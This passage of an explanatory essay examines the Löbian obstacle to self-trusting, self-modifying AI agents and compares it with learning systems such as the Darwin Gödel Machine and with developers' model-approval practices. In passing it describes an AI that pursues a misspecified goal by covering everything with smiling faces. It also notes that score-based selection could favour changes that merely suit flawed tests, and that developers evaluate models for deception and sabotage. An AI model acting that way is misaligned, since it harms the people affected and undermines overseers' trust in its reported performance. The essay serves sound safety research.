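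The model also treats every rewrite as an action that the agent must justify. In ordinary training, a separate program repeatedly updates the network's weights, and the network's own judgement plays no part. The problem of approving a successor arises only when a learning system chooses the changes itself, for example by rewriting its own code or selecting the training data for a later version.

### How well language models predict themselves

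The closest thing to self-trust that researchers have measured in language models is the models' ability to predict their own answers and errors. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether models could judge their own accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the answers it rates as 90 per cent likely are correct. Large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They could also learn to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer, but these estimates were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

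In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict features of its own behaviour, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second predicted it, which suggests it had some information about itself that the records lacked. It had this advantage on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

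An agent at the registers could use results like these to decide whether to delegate. It needs to be a little over 98 per cent sure that the helper is right, and a good record on similar problems might justify that. But calibration is an average over a set of questions, whereas □φ → φ covers each φ separately. A good average on easy questions can hide failures on the hard ones, which are the reason for building a better successor.

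### Sensors

The agents at the start of the 2013 draft receive no observations. To add sensors, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff move from PA to set theory. A single number can code any finite list of sensor readings, but not an infinite one, and a plan that responds to every possible infinite list is more complicated still. Set theory can describe all of these directly, but it is a lot of mathematics for an ability as simple as sensing.

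The Löbian obstacle arises whether or not the agent has sensors, because Löb's theorem applies to set theory too. Sensors do make monotonic deduction more of a problem, since any new reading may contradict an axiom that the agent cannot drop. A learning system can revise its beliefs to fit the reading.

Yudkowsky accepted this criticism soon after the draft appeared. In the edited transcript of an October 2013 discussion, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he says that first-order logic "is not a good fit for the environment", although it does fit transistors. He wanted an agent to reason about the world with probabilities and to prove theorems only about its own reasoning.

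### The successor's code

At the registers, the first agent can read the helper's code and prove that the helper writes a pair only after its checker accepts a proof. A neural network's code is also available, and the part that runs the network can be quite short. But that part mostly multiplies and adds large arrays of numbers, and no line gives the condition under which the network will act.

Here the model makes the problem look easier than it is. Even if the first agent had □φ → φ for every φ, to use it the agent would also have to show that the helper acts on φ only when φ has a proof. It usually can't show this when the helper is a trained network, so it never reaches the step where Löb's theorem matters.

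A designer can avoid some of this difficulty by letting a network make suggestions and putting a simple checker between it and the world, as Fallenstein and Soares did with their suggester. Similarly, in 2013 Yudkowsky didn't mind where a proof came from, as long as its source couldn't break out of its sandbox. Amodei asked whether he would also accept a vision system that had learned from data. Yudkowsky was content with one that only supplied beliefs, but he became nervous when learned components chose actions, especially actions that modified the system itself. Coding agents built on language models don't separate these roles, since the same network interprets the problem and decides what to change.

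### Goals that nobody has written down

The goal at the registers is a formula, which the helper shares. The abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* includes similar goals in its definition of tiling. A learning system's goal is harder to identify, because training rewards certain behaviour and many different goals could produce it.

Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that aims to make people smile and at first can do so only by making them happy. If it later becomes able to produce smiles directly, it may cover everything with smiling faces. Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI, and Amodei thought it must have a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well. He said the programmers had misunderstood, because they had only seen it produce happiness many times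 and did not know what it was aiming at.

Amodei suggested that AIs with serious flaws might fail before they became dangerous, so safety and working properly would tend to go together. Yudkowsky answered that a safe AI has to work properly, but an unsafe one can work properly too. He also distinguished errors of belief from errors of value. An agent that believes things fall upwards soon runs into trouble and can notice its mistake. If a rewrite alters a tenth of its goals, no observation will show it that the altered goals are wrong.

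The obstacle is the same whatever formula states the goal. But if nobody can state the goal, the first agent has nothing definite to prove about its successor. Yudkowsky expected about 10 per cent of the work to be specifying how the AI should arrive at its goals, and 90 per cent to be making the rest of the AI preserve this through self-improvement. The proof-based model deals with part of the second task and assumes the first is done.

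### Doing nothing, and doing well enough

The agent at the registers loses nothing by leaving them alone, but a self-driving car at speed has no such option, since braking, steering and continuing can each cause a crash. The designer can give a proof-based agent a fallback policy for such cases, but the agent must then prove that a successor is at least as good as the fallback, so it faces the same obstacle again.

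A neural network produces an output for every input, whether or not it has good grounds for that output. A learning agent with poor grounds for trusting itself might therefore well build successors and be wrong about them, whereas a proof-based agent would refuse to build them.

The register example also treats every outcome as either a success or a failure. The 2013 draft discusses three ways for an agent to deal with degrees of success.

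*Satisficing* means accepting any action whose expected value reaches a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is $5. A helper that is right 98.6 per cent of the time has an expected value of $5.72, so the agent may build it, even if a little more thought would have let it build one that was right 99.9 per cent of the time and worth $18.98. Satisficers can easily approve other satisficers with the same threshold, but partly because their standard is low. As in the coin example, they can also do badly when another program selects the proposals they see.

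*Maximising* means taking the action with the highest expected value. An agent's possible actions include building any program it could write, and a limited agent cannot compare them all. To maximise, it would have to know that none of the programs it hasn't considered would be a better helper.

*Improving step by step* means adopting a change if it is better than what the agent would otherwise do. The agent needs to make only one comparison at a time, but as with the Gödel machine, that comparison has to account for later improvements.

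None of these gave Yudkowsky and Herreshoff a satisfactory rule. In their abstract, they call the draft's extension to probabilities and expected utility "very crude". Changing the standard of success does not remove the obstacle if the agent must still prove that its successor meets the standard.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent can improve itself step by step much more easily if it can test a change instead of proving that the change is good. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a coding agent they built that rewrites itself this way. They consider proof impractical because the effect of a change depends on details that nobody can work out beforehand. For example, a new testing tool that seems certain to help may confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different setup.

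The system starts with a single agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, and those that already have many working children are less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature, and adds the feature to a copy of its code.
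3. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks. It begins with ten tasks and gives more to agents that look promising.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python problems from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had gained better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs, and a procedure for reviewing their own work. The language models' weights stayed the same, so the gains came from the code around them.

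Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions, and both did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so later agents' gains in coding did not help produce further improvements. The other had no archive and always built on the latest agent.

The Löbian obstacle never arises, because the system does not require any agent to trust the next one. Even a new agent that scores lower than its parent can stay in the archive and may later have better descendants. A fixed program that the agents cannot edit selects which agents to keep and which to use as parents. In this respect the design resembles the separate rule for building successors, since the designer decides in advance what the agents cannot change.

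Some other systems remove part of this boundary. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. But a system that accepts changes to this procedure because they raise its test scores still relies on those tests being a good guide.

#### What the scores measure

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is also better at improving itself, since improving itself is a coding task. This is plausible, but an agent can be good at fixing bugs and bad at choosing what to change next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that addresses this problem by evaluating each agent together with its descendants, a group called a clade.

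The benchmarks also have problems. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified because people had filtered it to remove unsolvable tasks. But in February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The research group Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. The comparison between 20 and 50 per cent is more reliable than either figure alone because the first and last agents used the same language model and faced the same kind of tests. But the system also chose parent agents by these scores, so it could favour changes that happened to suit the tests. Polyglot is less well known, and Zhang and colleagues thought models were less likely to have trained on it.

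In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky had described almost this procedure as something to avoid. He imagined a system that mutates policies, runs them in simulation and keeps whichever worked best the last thousand times. If the policies also governed self-modification, he said, getting anything useful out of the result safely might take another 50 years of research. The Darwin Gödel Machine is much weaker than the system he had in mind, and Zhang and colleagues ran it in a sandbox under human oversight.

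### How developers approve new models

Companies that develop large language models also rely mainly on tests to decide whether to release a new one. They check whether a model can help with dangerous tasks and how it behaves when given chances to deceive or exceed its instructions, and they publish many of the results in documents called system cards. Some also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A pilot report that Anthropic published in 2025, for instance, concluded that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low but not negligible.

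In these procedures, unlike in the toy model, people decide whether to approve a new model, even if an earlier one helped write its code or run its tests. They approve one generation at a time and can withdraw a model if they find a problem, whereas the agent at the registers has to justify a successor that will act, and perhaps build others, without it.

Test results may not hold under new conditions, a weakness that a general proof would not have. Yudkowsky said that if a thousand draws from a barrel had gone well, he would happily trust the next draw from the same barrel. He objected to extending this trust to a system that had since become much more intelligent or moved to a very different situation, because the next draw would then come from a different barrel. A safety case can argue that the tests resemble the conditions of use, but that argument depends on judgement and becomes harder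 to make as the system becomes more capable than its testers.

### Machines that write proofs

The model assumes that an agent can prove substantial facts about its own software. This assumption looks more plausible now than it did in 2013, when such an agent seemed remote because people had to guide most large formal proofs. In MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scaled badly, both because of the computation it required and because people had to spend many hours writing a correct specification.

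Fallenstein expected future AIs to overcome this. They would not tire of turning an intuition into a long chain of dull lemmas, and their designers might be able to give them intuitions about code that translate easily into proofs. They might prove that an image-recognition program always finishes within a certain number of steps, or that it works correctly under assumptions that have nearly always held in practice, but Fallenstein did not expect them to prove much about objects such as chairs.

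AI systems can now write many formal proofs. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved three of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in Lean, after people had translated the problems into Lean's formal language. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could write the hints that an automatic verifier needs to check a program. The best model succeeded on 68 per cent of more than 750 programs. Later systems are stronger than either.

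AlphaProof combines a learned system that searches for proofs with a simple checker that accepts or rejects them, which is close to how the proof-based agent works. It shows that a network can be useful inside such a design even if nobody understands its weights. But as Muehlhauser points out, a proof that a program meets its specification is of little use if the specification is wrong, as with one of the bugs in Intel's processor. A network that can prove things about the programs it writes may also be unable to prove anything interesting about itself.

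### The dispute over relevance

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not predict that the obstacle would block AI, so the dispute was over whether studying it would help anyone build AI safely. According to MIRI's (2014) summary of the 2013 conversation, Steinhardt thought that statistical methods can be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical methods were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky thought that a safe AI would need lawful probabilistic reasoning and a goal its makers could inspect, and that statistics about its past behaviour were not enough.

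#### A small chance of error, many times over

In the interview, Fallenstein's case for proofs starts from the number of times an AI might rewrite itself. If it does so a billion times and each rewrite has less than a one-in-100-billion chance of corrupting its goals, the total risk is below 1 per cent. If each rewrite instead carries an independent 0.1 per cent risk, the AI has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand rewrites with its goals intact. Fallenstein argued that experiments can't give an AI the required confidence, because an early version can't simulate what it will do once it is far more intelligent. Formal proof was the only known way to become that sure of an abstract conclusion. The AI would prove that a program behaves properly on ideal hardware, then use probabilities and error correction to deal with real hardware.

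Steinhardt preferred to use a martingale, a process in probability theory whose expected next value always equals its present value. Suppose we can define a measure of danger that is never negative, starts at 0.01, and reaches 1 if the AI's goals become corrupted. If no rewrite raises this measure on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most 1 per cent, however many rewrites there are. This bound does not require errors to be independent or any single step to be almost perfectly safe.

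Fallenstein accepted that this was more flexible but thought the AI would still need extremely high confidence in most of its rewrites. The mathematics does not quite require that, since one rewrite could carry some risk if others lowered the danger. It is harder to find a measure of danger and show that it does not rise on average when the next rewrite installs a program the AI does not yet understand. Showing this again requires a general argument about the successor's reasoning, though not necessarily a proof in PA.

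#### Whether anyone runs into Löb's theorem

In the comments on Muehlhauser's post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, Steinhardt objected that people seem able to predict their own future behaviour despite Löb's theorem. He had seen no argument that AIs would be different. Programmers also routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method can decide such facts for every program.

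In his example, an AI might verify a rewrite by dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many groups. It draws an arrow from one group to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. If no path of arrows leads to a group that contains a bad state, the real program cannot reach a bad state. A computer can check this easily. The method rejects some safe rewrites, but the AI can choose rewrites that are easy to check.

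Fallenstein replied that the undecidability of programs in general was not the issue. Steinhardt's method involves reasoning about the details of one particular program, but the first AI in a long series has to approve a program that will write another, and so on for perhaps a million generations, and it could not understand the later designs even if it saw them. It therefore needs a general reason to think that each AI will reason correctly about the next, and this is where the obstacle appears. As a test case, Fallenstein suggested a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that makes billions of small changes to itself while trying to keep its values. Fallenstein expected the emulation either to go wrong or to stop early for lack of confidence, unless it used formally verified proofs.

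Steinhardt agreed with Fallenstein's account of where they differed. He thought there was probably some way of reasoning, closer to human thought, that would avoid Löb's theorem and still be safe enough. His main complaint was that MIRI had given only abstract arguments, while every concrete example he knew from AI and verification was evidence against them. Fallenstein could offer toy models but no realistic AI that ran into the obstacle, because nobody could yet write down a realistic AI of that kind.

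Christiano, whose work on probabilistic reflection had started the exchange, defended the research on narrower grounds. He argued that people can do something without anyone understanding how they do it, and wrote that no formal framework yet captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". Muehlhauser also quoted him as saying that nobody expected the world to end because an AI could not handle the Löbian obstacle. On this view, the obstacle is a precise problem that any consistent account of reflective reasoning has to solve, and it is useful because existing methods fail to solve it.

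The success of learning systems doesn't refute this defence, because it doesn't require real AIs to use PA. But the defence holds only if some form of the difficulty remains when the agent no longer relies on proofs. The coin example and the paradoxical sentences about probabilities suggest that it does, but the self-trust theorem for logical inductors shows that much of the difficulty can disappear.

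The two sides also disagreed about when and how to work on such problems. Karnofsky expected more advanced AI tools to make the hardest ones easier later, while Yudkowsky feared there might be too little time by then. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in ordinary English was enough to interest academics, who are trained to make problems formal. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve at least half of a problem before it could hand the rest to others. This helps explain why he and Herreshoff wrote about proofs in first-order logic even though he thought logic fit the world poorly. Using logic allowed them to state one problem exactly enough for others to work on it.
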